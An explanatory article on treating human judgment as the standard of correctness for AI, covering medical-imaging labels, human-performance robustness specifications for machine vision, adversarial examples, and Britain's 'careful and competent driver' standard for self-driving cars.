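# Human performance as the standard of correctness for AI, and where it breaks down

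## What does it mean to define correct behaviour as what a competent human would do?

A payroll programmer can write a specification that states in advance what the program must output for every employee, and anyone can check the results against it. For many tasks that AI systems now perform, nobody knows how to write such a specification. Developers often use human performance as the standard instead, and count an output as correct if a competent human would have given it, or if it is at least as good as a human's. A specification of this form is a human-performance criterion.

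Almost any adult can tell whether an image contains a car, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) can usually tell whether a scan shows cancer, and most users have an opinion about which of two chatbot replies is better. None of these people could write out the rule behind their answer in a form that a computer could run, so developers pay people, known as annotators, to draw boxes round cars, read scans or choose between replies. The developers store each answer with its example as the reference label. The literature usually calls this label "ground truth", a term from satellite mapping, where it meant data collected on site.

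Developers then divide the labelled examples into training data and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels in the training data. The test set is kept out of training, and the system's accuracy is the share of test examples for which its output matches the label. When annotators disagree about an example, someone has to combine their answers into one label, most simply by majority vote. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, a study of diabetic eye disease, note that specialists usually prefer to have the graders discuss a case until all agree.

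### Why nobody can write the rule

Car engineers ran into this problem early because ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, assumes that they can completely specify a component's safety requirements and then verify each design step against them. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined how much of the standard's software section still applies when a component learns from examples. They used pedestrian detection as their running case.

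It is easy to state a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair, with one arm and their head hidden behind an object, is still a pedestrian despite failing this condition. A necessary condition is also easy to state, since all pedestrians are less than eight feet tall, but postboxes meet it too. These two conditions aren't enough to classify things under eight feet tall that lack a full set of visible limbs.

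Even the sufficient condition is hard to apply to images, because it defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "arm" and "head", while the camera delivers pixel values, and nobody has a definition of a leg in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception systems with simulators, describes the same difficulty as circular. To state formally that a system detected every pedestrian in an image, one must already know where the pedestrians are, and a faultless method of finding that out would be what the engineers were trying to build. A simulator avoids this problem because whoever places a pedestrian in the scene knows where it is. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries a dictionary definition, Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", but taken literally this excludes wheelchair users, so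 a car could ignore them and still meet the specification.

Some related requirements can be written as rules. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar and laser sensors. Since pedestrians are obstacles, this rule is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but it fails when the car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is the person. Engineers can also write partial specifications, such as that moving a pedestrian to another part of the image, or adding snow, should leave the classification unchanged. Researchers have tried to settle how much image degradation a system must tolerate by testing human eyesight. Such constraints are valuable because they cover every possible image, but they do not determine which images contain a pedestrian.

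*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit specification of what a perception system must detect. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept it as a substitute for a real specification, and their reasons seem right. Unlike a specification, which covers an unlimited number of cases, a training set covers only the cases somebody happened to collect, and the dangerous ones are often rare. The training process doesn't verify anything either, because it makes the model fit those same examples by construction. By their weighted count, the lack of a specification rules out about half of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, even if engineers can understand the model's inner workings.

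The instructions to annotators are also hard to fix in advance. One developer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described working out the object classes and accuracy levels step by step with the outside firms that do the labelling, so part of the specification develops during labelling. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), the ISO 26262 standard still does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, the kind of model that most of these systems use. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 gives the fullest guidance, but gaps remain.

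### The usual notation

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define a perception task as a function T: X → Y. X is the set of possible inputs, such as camera images, Y is the set of possible outputs, such as boxes drawn round vehicles, and T(x) is the correct output for input x. Engineers build a component, C: X → Y, to approximate T. An output y is a misperception when y ≠ T(x).

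The definition is exact, but nobody has T, the function that gives the correct answer for every input. Developers have human answers, H(x), for a finite number of inputs, and they report how often C(x) differs from H(x) as the error rate. This measured rate is guaranteed to equal the true error rate only if H and T agree on every test case. Suppose the question is yes or no and the annotators are wrong on one case in ten. A flawless system then scores 90%, and a system that gives the same answers as the annotators, mistakes included, scores 100%.

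### Definition, evidence and bar

Whether H can be wrong at all depends on what the human answer is doing there. If the question is which of two replies people prefer, then the human answer is the definition of correctness. An annotator may click the wrong button, and the annotators may have different tastes from the eventual users, but there is nothing further to consult, no hidden fact about the replies that would overrule everybody's preference. (Developers also train chatbots on such comparisons, which brings troubles of its own.)

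Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what the radiologist writes. The radiologist's answer is evidence of a fact, and a biopsy can show that it was wrong. Human performance can also serve only as the level a program must reach, while biopsies determine which answers are correct. For example, a hospital might check both its radiologists and a program against biopsies and require the program to miss no more cancers than the radiologists do.

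Whether a photograph shows a car is a question of both evidence and definition. Whether a car was in the street doesn't depend on who looks at the photograph, but people must decide whether a car on a billboard or a burnt-out wreck counts.

Labels do not record whether a human judgment is evidence of the right answer or the definition of it, so the first can become the second without anyone noticing. For example, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that developers of hiring software commonly label applicants as successful if they passed all their interviews. An interviewer's approval is at best evidence that somebody will do the job well, but using it as the label makes it the definition of a good candidate.

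### How one dataset changed roles

ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software labelled the images by searching radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, including pneumonia. Each label is therefore a program's interpretation of a radiologist's report, rather than a person's direct judgment of the image. *TieNet* (2018) uses these labels as "ground truth" for training (quotation marks in the original). *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) compared the labels with the images and found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation had stated.

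The labelling errors can be crude. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from a similar collection in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia. The software labelled the image as pneumonia because the report contained the word. Much research on chest imaging still relies on these collections.

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the ChestX-ray14 dataset to detect pneumonia. The training labels were rather indirect evidence about the patients' lungs. For the test, four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 images without any information about the patients. Each radiologist and the network were then scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported cases that are right with the share of true cases found. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the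 radiologists averaged 0.387, though the best of the four scored 0.442. The paper presents this as detecting pneumonia at a level above practising radiologists.

Nobody had independently confirmed the pneumonias. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe scoring each of the five sets of answers against the other four, so the radiologists' labels were both the correct answers and the standard CheXNet had to beat. A radiologist also lost points for disagreeing with CheXNet. The result supports the claim that CheXNet agreed with the group somewhat better than the group's average member did, which was a real achievement for 2017. The test could not establish that CheXNet finds more pneumonia than a radiologist does.

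### Measuring agreement

With human labels as the only yardstick, it matters how far the humans agree, and the plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two radiologists, A and B, read the same 100 scans:

| | B: cancer | B: no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cancer | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no cancer | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 scans out of 100, which sounds good. Yet each of them reports cancer on only 10, and two readers who scattered their 10 positives at random would also agree most of the time. Both would say "cancer" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the scans and "no cancer" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone yields agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

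κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 fits the table, which shows that when one reader reports a cancer, the other confirms it only half the time.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agree on 85%, compared with 52% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.69. The raw agreement is lower than for the 100 scans but kappa is higher, because abnormal findings were common among the recordings and agreement on normal cases did not dominate the result. The result also depends on how chance is defined. If each reader is assumed to toss a fair coin, chance agreement is 50%, and the chance-corrected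 agreement for the 100 scans is 0.80 instead of 0.44.

Kappa measures how consistently readers agree, so readers can score highly and still be wrong together. Two radiologists who labelled 900 reports for *TieNet* reached a high kappa of 84.3%, but they were agreeing about what the reports said, which may differ from what the X-rays show. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) addresses the discrepancy between labels taken from reports and labels from radiologists who look at the image, with the image labels decided by a majority vote of five radiologists.

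### Five tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied what happens when experts closely examine such labels. For 11 months in 2019, they followed the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers, who were radiologists, decided whether to adopt five AI tools. The developers had reported high scores, mostly as AUC, a measure of how well a tool separates diseased from healthy cases (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). The managers then ran pilots to test the tools against their own labels.

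| Tool and task | Reported score | Developers' reference labels | Hospital's labels in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline its regions on MRI | 0.79 to 0.91 (a similar measure) | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age: estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
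| Mammogram: mark lesions as malignant or benign | 0.93 | Biopsy results within 120 days | One radiologist's reading for most cases |
| Breast ultrasound: classify a lesion | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Biopsy or follow-up for some cases, one radiologist's reading for most |
| Chest triage: sort X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years' experience | Consensus of two chest radiologists |

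(The four chest radiologists match the description of CheXNet's four exactly, and were probably the same people.)

None of the five tools met expectations. "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it," said one manager about the brain tumour tool. To find out why, the managers compared how the labels had been made with how they themselves reach a diagnosis. The readers in the mammogram study had seen only the current image, because the developers wanted the readers and the program to work from the same input. In practice, a radiologist who ignores a patient's earlier images commits malpractice. The hospital's radiologists follow changes across several appointments, order ultrasound or further scans, examine the patient, and weigh age, family history and past surgery. If they are still unsure, they can ask for a biopsy. Lebovitz and colleagues call this the experts' know-how,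 and they call the bare verdict recorded in a dataset the experts' know-what.

Their two accounts differ on the source of the mammogram tool's labels. The 2021 paper lists biopsy results, while the 2023 article describes a breast cancer tool whose labels came from a panel reading single mammograms. Biopsies may have supplied the correct answers and the panel the human score to beat, which would be another case of confusing the evidence for the correct answer with the standard for performance.

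The pilots had the same weakness as the claims they were meant to check. If the 2021 table is right, the hospital took a tool trained on biopsies and judged it, in most cases, against one radiologist's opinion. The managers came to realise that when the tool and the radiologist disagreed, they could not tell from that alone which was wrong. One said that each had often been wrong. The manager assessing the bone age tool said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." For bone age and the edges of brain tumours, there was no outside check, only several accepted methods that gave different answers.

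Some of the labels recorded the department's decisions rather than evidence about patients. Before the chest pilot, the managers moved cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients went to the front of the queue. No new medical finding prompted the change. An X-ray reader can be wrong about whether a patient's heart is enlarged, but it was up to the department to decide if an enlarged heart should count as abnormal in that queue.

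The managers took three tools further. They accepted false alarms from the chest tool because radiologists would still make every diagnosis, and they thought their existing methods for brain tumours and bone age were poor enough that an imperfect tool might improve on them. The two breast cancer tools stalled. Their tasks were the only two with a recognised outside medical check, biopsy or long-term follow-up, and the hospital had neither for most of the pilot cases.

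## How can human eyesight be turned into a test for machine vision?

Researchers can measure how much frost can be added to a photograph of a car before people stop recognising the car. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) builds a specification on such measurements. Under its rule, a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the machine's either. The rule doesn't require a definition of a car in pixels, which nobody can give. It limits how far a program's answers may vary when bad weather, poor light or a bad camera degrades the picture, and engineers can check automatically whether a program stays within that limit.

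*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version by much the same group, used a formula from vision research instead of human participants to estimate whether a person could notice a distortion. The group took a street photograph, added noise that was too faint to notice according to the formula, and ran YOLOv4, then a leading object detector, on both versions. In the noisy version, YOLOv4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the clean one.

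### Scoring the change

The settings of an image editor are a poor guide to what a viewer sees, because the same increase in brightness may reveal a car in a dark photograph but wash it out in a pale one. Hu and colleagues therefore score the visible change, Δv, by comparing the original image x with the altered image x′ using two existing formulas. VSNR estimates whether a person could see any difference, and equals infinity if not. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A VIF of 1 means full quality, and more than 1 means that the change improved the image.

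- Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1
- Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

A score of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means that no visual information is left. The score suits noise, blur and changes of light or colour, but not geometric changes such as moving an object. Geometric changes also require different behaviour, because the box that a detector draws round the object should move with it, while the label should stay the same.

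To choose realistic changes, the group went through a published checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of the 50 changes available in two software libraries, 45 could plausibly cause a hazard, 31 of those could vary continuously, and the group kept eight.

### The two requirements

Correctness preservation concerns accuracy, m. Up to some limit t_c on the visible change, a program must be right at least as often on altered images as on the originals:

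m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Prediction preservation concerns s, the share of images on which the program gives the same answer before and after the change. Up to a limit t_p, this share must be at least as high as it is for the very slightest changes, those below a tiny value ε:

s(pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

The comparison uses slightly changed images because an unaltered image always gets the same answer as itself, which would set a standard of 100% that might be unattainable. Checking s requires no reference labels, so engineers can do it on unannotated images.

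The paper illustrates both with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on three photographs and six brightened versions of them. ResNet50 is right on one of the three originals and on two of the six brightened images. Its accuracy is one third both times, so it meets the correctness-preservation requirement. It keeps its original answer on all three of the least altered images, but on only five of the six overall. Since 83% is less than 100%, it fails prediction preservation. (Presumably it swapped one wrong label for another, as its accuracy didn't move.)

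So a model that is wrong two times in three can satisfy a correctness requirement, because both inequalities compare the model with itself. A program that answered "not a car" to every picture would meet them both. Prediction preservation can even penalise an improvement, since the car that YOLOv4 found only in the noisy photograph would count against the model. Engineers who use these requirements still have to specify separately how accurate the program must be on ordinary images.

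### Finding the limit

The limits come from an experiment with about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose "car" or "not car". A noise pattern between images cut short any further processing in the brain. The researchers tested each of the eight changes with 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

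The group sorted the altered images by Δv, divided them into intervals and computed human accuracy in each. They smoothed the resulting curve and set t_c to the lowest Δv at which a statistical test showed accuracy significantly below that on the originals. They found t_p in the same way from the share of unchanged answers, using the least altered 5% of pairs as the baseline. The human-tolerated range is everything up to the limit.

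| Change | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for prediction (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

(For brightness, the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.) With frost, a program's accuracy must not drop for Δv up to 0.84, and its answers must stay as stable as under barely visible frost for Δv up to 0.91.

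At a Δv of 0.98, blur has destroyed nearly all the visual information according to the formula, yet people could still pick out cars. With colour jitter, they began to fail at 0.48. These limits would be closer together if Δv measured how recognisable a car is. Because it doesn't, each kind of change, or at least each family of changes, needs its own experiment. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, later found that the effects of four kinds of noise on people were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were those of five kinds of blur.

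This design uses human answers in two ways. ImageNet's labels, from people who could look for as long as they liked, serve as evidence of whether there is a car in the picture. The answers people give after looking for only 200 milliseconds are the standard the machine has to meet.

### Thirteen models

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers. Six were trained on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small, blurry images for which the team had run a second human experiment. None of the classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence.

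No ImageNet model lost much more than half a percentage point of accuracy under any of the changes tested, but even a loss that small could fail the test. With Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard error of 0.0061. A model passed only if its estimated drop plus 1.645 standard errors was no more than zero, and ResNet50's total was 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145. A model whose true accuracy didn't change at all would also fail about 95 times in 100, because passing requires strong evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen. The CIFAR-10 models had larger losses, in the worst case from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

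Comparing the two requirements is more useful, because it can reveal a weakness that accuracy alone does not show. For JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven on both the standard benchmark and correctness preservation, but last on prediction preservation. It changed its answer on about 6% of the images.

### What a glance leaves out

The 200-millisecond limit keeps the comparison fair by giving people one glance at an image, since the classifiers get one pass over it. But a driver who is unsure about a shape in the fog keeps looking, so the human-tolerated range understates what people can recognise. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) separates fast recognition by appearance from slower reasoning about what a thing is. For example, a person walking beside a bicycle looks a lot like a cyclist, and it may take a moment's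 thought to notice that nobody is riding. The 200-millisecond experiment measures fast recognition, which seems the right comparison for a child who runs into the road but too lenient for a stationary object far ahead.

The limits also apply only to the question and kind of image used to measure them. For frost, t_c was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the small images in CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues showed that random subsets of their ImageNet data gave the same curves, so the limits carry over to similar images, but a night-time pedestrian detector would need a new experiment. Each limit is an average, so a small, distant car may vanish from a particular image well before Δv reaches 0.84. Some realistic changes, such as a pedestrian putting on different clothes, have no score.

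A third weakness is that the test requires nothing of the machine beyond the point where people start to fail. A car may carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, and it would be odd to excuse the car for missing a pedestrian because a person would have missed them too. Salay and Czarnecki treat the human range as a minimum and do not want to reproduce human weaknesses. Shen and colleagues dropped the cut-off and compared people with networks over the whole scale from 0 to 1, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of damage and 16 categories of object. No network matched human accuracy throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. But under heavy Gaussian noise, above a Δv of about 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people. A test that stops where human performance drops would give little weight to this advantage, and would not reveal whether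 a later version had lost it.

### Two opposite failures

Hu and colleagues average over randomly chosen changes. A program can do well on average and still fail on an adversarial example, an input with a change computed specifically to fool it, often one that people cannot see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares this failure with its opposite. Let f(x) be the machine's label for an image x, and O(x) the label people give it. Let x* be a slightly altered copy of an image on which the two labels agree.

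- Excessive sensitivity: O(x*) = O(x) but f(x*) ≠ f(x). People see the same thing and the machine's answer changes.
- Excessive invariance: O(x*) ≠ O(x) but f(x*) = f(x). People see something else and the machine's answer stays the same.

The usual defence against adversarial examples is to train a model on attacked images until its answer stays the same for every change up to some size ε, generally measured in pixel values. ε is hard to choose because pixel distance is a bad measure of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, next to a copy of the original with random noise that is exactly the same size as that change but that no viewer would notice. If ε is large enough to cover the noise, the model must also call the pineapple a goldfinch, and if ε is smaller, the noise may still fool the model. They also prove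 that finding a distance measure that always fits human labels is as hard as the classification task itself. Δv is closer to human vision than pixel distance is, but no such formula can replace asking people.

Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A mathematical proof showed that one model labelled 87% of the test images correctly and would keep the same labels as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to turn them into other digits, and a panel of people labelled the results. The model agreed with the panel on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even if the edits turned the image into a different digit. When people gave altered digits a new label, an ordinary network with no defence agreed with them 51% of the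 time, compared with 8% to 27% for models hardened against such changes.

The rule "if people's answer stays the same, the machine's should too" only rules out reacting to changes in an image that don't affect people's answer. It requires nothing of the machine when people's answer changes, so the program that always answers "not a car" passes. A fuller specification would also include altered images on which people change their answer, and require the machine to change its answer to match.

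### Machine vision in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 results for noise, frost and similar damage are now out of date. Models trained on billions of web images have already processed many blurry and noisy ones, and their scores on the older benchmarks have levelled off. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six artificial distortions that were unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 19 people in a laboratory and showed them each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as Hu's participants had. The best model did far better than the best human on three distortions and roughly the same on the other three, though people still did better on the most extreme version of one.

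*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grades distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy rather than by an image-quality formula. Models were usually more accurate than people on clear images, but people often did better under strong blurring. For models that answer questions about pictures, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found that how bad an image looks only weakly predicts how much accuracy falls. A mild glass-like blur reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, and some resampling and warping reduced it by up to 34 points.

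Classifiers are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 hardened classifiers, and the most robust on CIFAR-10 classified 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks. It scored 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) put average human accuracy on attacked images at about 90%. Of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled its model, it judged 727 to be invalid tests. Some of these attacks had changed what people saw, so a model that kept its original answer would have shown excessive invariance.

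Hardening a classifier against adversarial attack doesn't make it categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two hardened classifiers give opposite answers, and had ten people choose between the two answers. Each person's choice had to match one of the two models, so average agreement was bound to be 50%. One model could still have matched people much more often than the others, but all four fell between 48.6% and 51.3%. Another 17 hardened models, which weren't used to design the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 models were no closer to people than the rest.

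The widest gaps are now on tasks that require looking at an image several times. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of the six frontier models tested in July 2026, solved 10.6%. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) also reported consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 questions that people find easy. Neither requirement from 2022 would catch these failures, because both concern what happens when an image gets worse, and these models fail on the original image.

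## Which human driver should a self-driving car match?

Hu and colleagues based their human standard on people who signed up on Mechanical Turk, which is reasonable for the task of spotting a car in a photograph. Driving ability varies much more. Driving examiners, nervous beginners and drunk drivers are all on the road, so a rule that a self-driving car must drive as well as a human is too vague to apply until someone specifies which human.

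In Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, put three candidates to consultation. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a self-driving vehicle could have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

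The average driver is easier to beat than the careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose that sober, attentive people drive 95% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while everyone else has 21. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but would still crash 50% more often than a careful one.

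A driver who never causes an at-fault crash is a stricter standard than a careful driver in one respect, since even careful people occasionally cause a crash. But this standard counts only crashes that are the car's fault, so it might excuse one that a careful driver would have avoided. For example, if another driver swerves into the car's lane and the car hits them, the other driver is usually at fault, even if a careful driver would have braked in time.

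All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard, and some thought all three options were too low. In January 2022 the commissions recommended that legislation should require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a standard, which left the choice to ministers. The government then proposed the competent and careful driver. In its own consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

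### The 2024 Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. These definitions give engineers little guidance. When judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under section 2 of the Act, the statement must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better than it would have been without them. Before the statement can take effect, ministers must consult industry, road users and road safety organisations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it.

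The second aim concerns the country's roads as a whole, so even careful self-driving cars could fail to meet it. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), a professional body, warns that self-driving cars may add to traffic, particularly if they drive around empty. If they crashed 30% less often per mile than the drivers they replaced but drove 50% more miles, there would be 5% more crashes than before (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

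### The draft principles of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement for consultation that sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equivalent to careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is above the average, which includes people who have the necessary skills but don't always take care. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked what a better than careful and competent driver would do, many of the answers described the same behaviour as for a careful and competent one. A forthcoming UN regulation uses the same level, so a stricter British rule would give manufacturers extra requirements. The department expects that this would delay the vehicles and any improvement in safety they bring.

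The draft then lists ten principles of good driving. A vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, respond to hazards early, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. It should improve safety for all road users without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, take care around the most vulnerable, and respond to the emergency services. It should operate only within its design limits and suit the territory where it drives.

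Some people had suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to the safest few per cent of them. The department rejected this mainly because there will not be enough data. If careful drivers have one serious crash per ten million miles, a fleet with exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering 30 million miles without one. So even with no serious crashes, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse than careful drivers. Britain has no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale. The department adds that crash rates differ between types of road, that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that crash figures are only available once a vehicle is on the road, which is too late to help decide whether to authorise it.

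The choice of behaviours over numbers changes the role of the human driver. With a "level of safety", human drivers are a benchmark, because their crashes and injuries can be counted and compared with those of self-driving vehicles. The draft principles come closer to defining safe driving as careful driving. The department links the two by assuming that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as they are. This may hold for the situations that examiners test. But a driving test works for people partly because someone who handles 40 minutes of traffic sensibly can probably handle many other situations, and a machine may fail in situations that no examiner would think to include.

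Other authorities are also working with driving behaviours. The British agency that runs driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to be accepted for training as a driving examiner.

Under Principle 10, anyone who argues that a vehicle is safe by comparing it with human drivers, or by using data from them, should use comparable locations and circumstances. The data should also be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This rules out a simple comparison with the national average and makes figures from American cities hard to use. But all three conditions concern care rather than skill, so a sober, attentive, law-abiding person who judges gaps badly would qualify. The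 crash rate of drivers who meet these conditions is also hard to calculate. Police may record that a driver who crashed had been drinking, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which is much harder to find out.

### Objections to the standard

The department had already called for evidence in the summer of 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary of the responses (2026) contains most of the objections people still make.

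Some respondents thought the level was too low. They argued that it implied the government accepted the current number of deaths and serious injuries, and that it was unambitious for machines that can detect more than people and never get distracted. Some of them compared cars with trains and planes, which the public expects to be much safer. CIHT made a similar objection in 2026, asking for a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries rather than parity with careful drivers. It accepts that a higher standard may go beyond international requirements, but thinks this should not deter the government.

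The department's best reply is that if the cars are safer than the people they would replace, more people will die for every year spent meeting a stricter standard. Its other reply, that nobody has defined a higher standard, is weak because nobody has defined this one either. The department concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses. The Dutch proposal also shows that one can describe a better driver without inventing a new kind of measurement.

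A second group of respondents objected that "careful and competent" was vague. They said that it means different things to different people, and that court cases on careless and dangerous driving provide no absolute standard. Members of the public who attended six workshops commissioned by the department also often found the phrase ambiguous, though they accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

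The government answers the charge of vagueness with the list of behaviours, which only partly resolves it. The draft includes "timely" action on hazards, for example, but doesn't define how late is too late. In its response to the consultation (2026), ITS UK, a transport technology industry association, supports the draft as a foundation but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

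Others doubted that anyone could measure the comparison, and one respondent to the Department for Transport wondered whether it was possible to identify careful and competent drivers to compare the vehicles with. Several companies thought the comparison unnecessary and wanted the authorities to rely on the safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer sets out its safety claims and the evidence for them. The department plans to test behaviour before authorisation, through simulation, track tests and road trials, and to monitor outcomes afterwards. Each year the Secretary of State must report on how the fleet performs, including whether it meets the Act's two aims. To judge that, the government will still need to know how safe careful drivers are, but only once the cars are in use.

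The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not seem to have published its response by early December. It will next lay a draft before Parliament, and it expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. Local politicians are also working on their own conditions. In October the London Assembly's Transport Committee published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), which treats road danger as one of several criteria for allowing driverless passenger services, along with congestion, accessibility and passenger safety.

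### The careful driver as a formula

UN Regulation 157 defines the careful driver much more precisely than the British draft does. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on highways, and it includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. Engineers run a model and the automated system through the same simulated traffic. If the model avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too.

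Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how both models handle a cut-in, where a slower car moves over from the next lane. The first model works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane. When it goes further, the model starts to perceive a cut-in.
2. The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake, 1.15 seconds in total.
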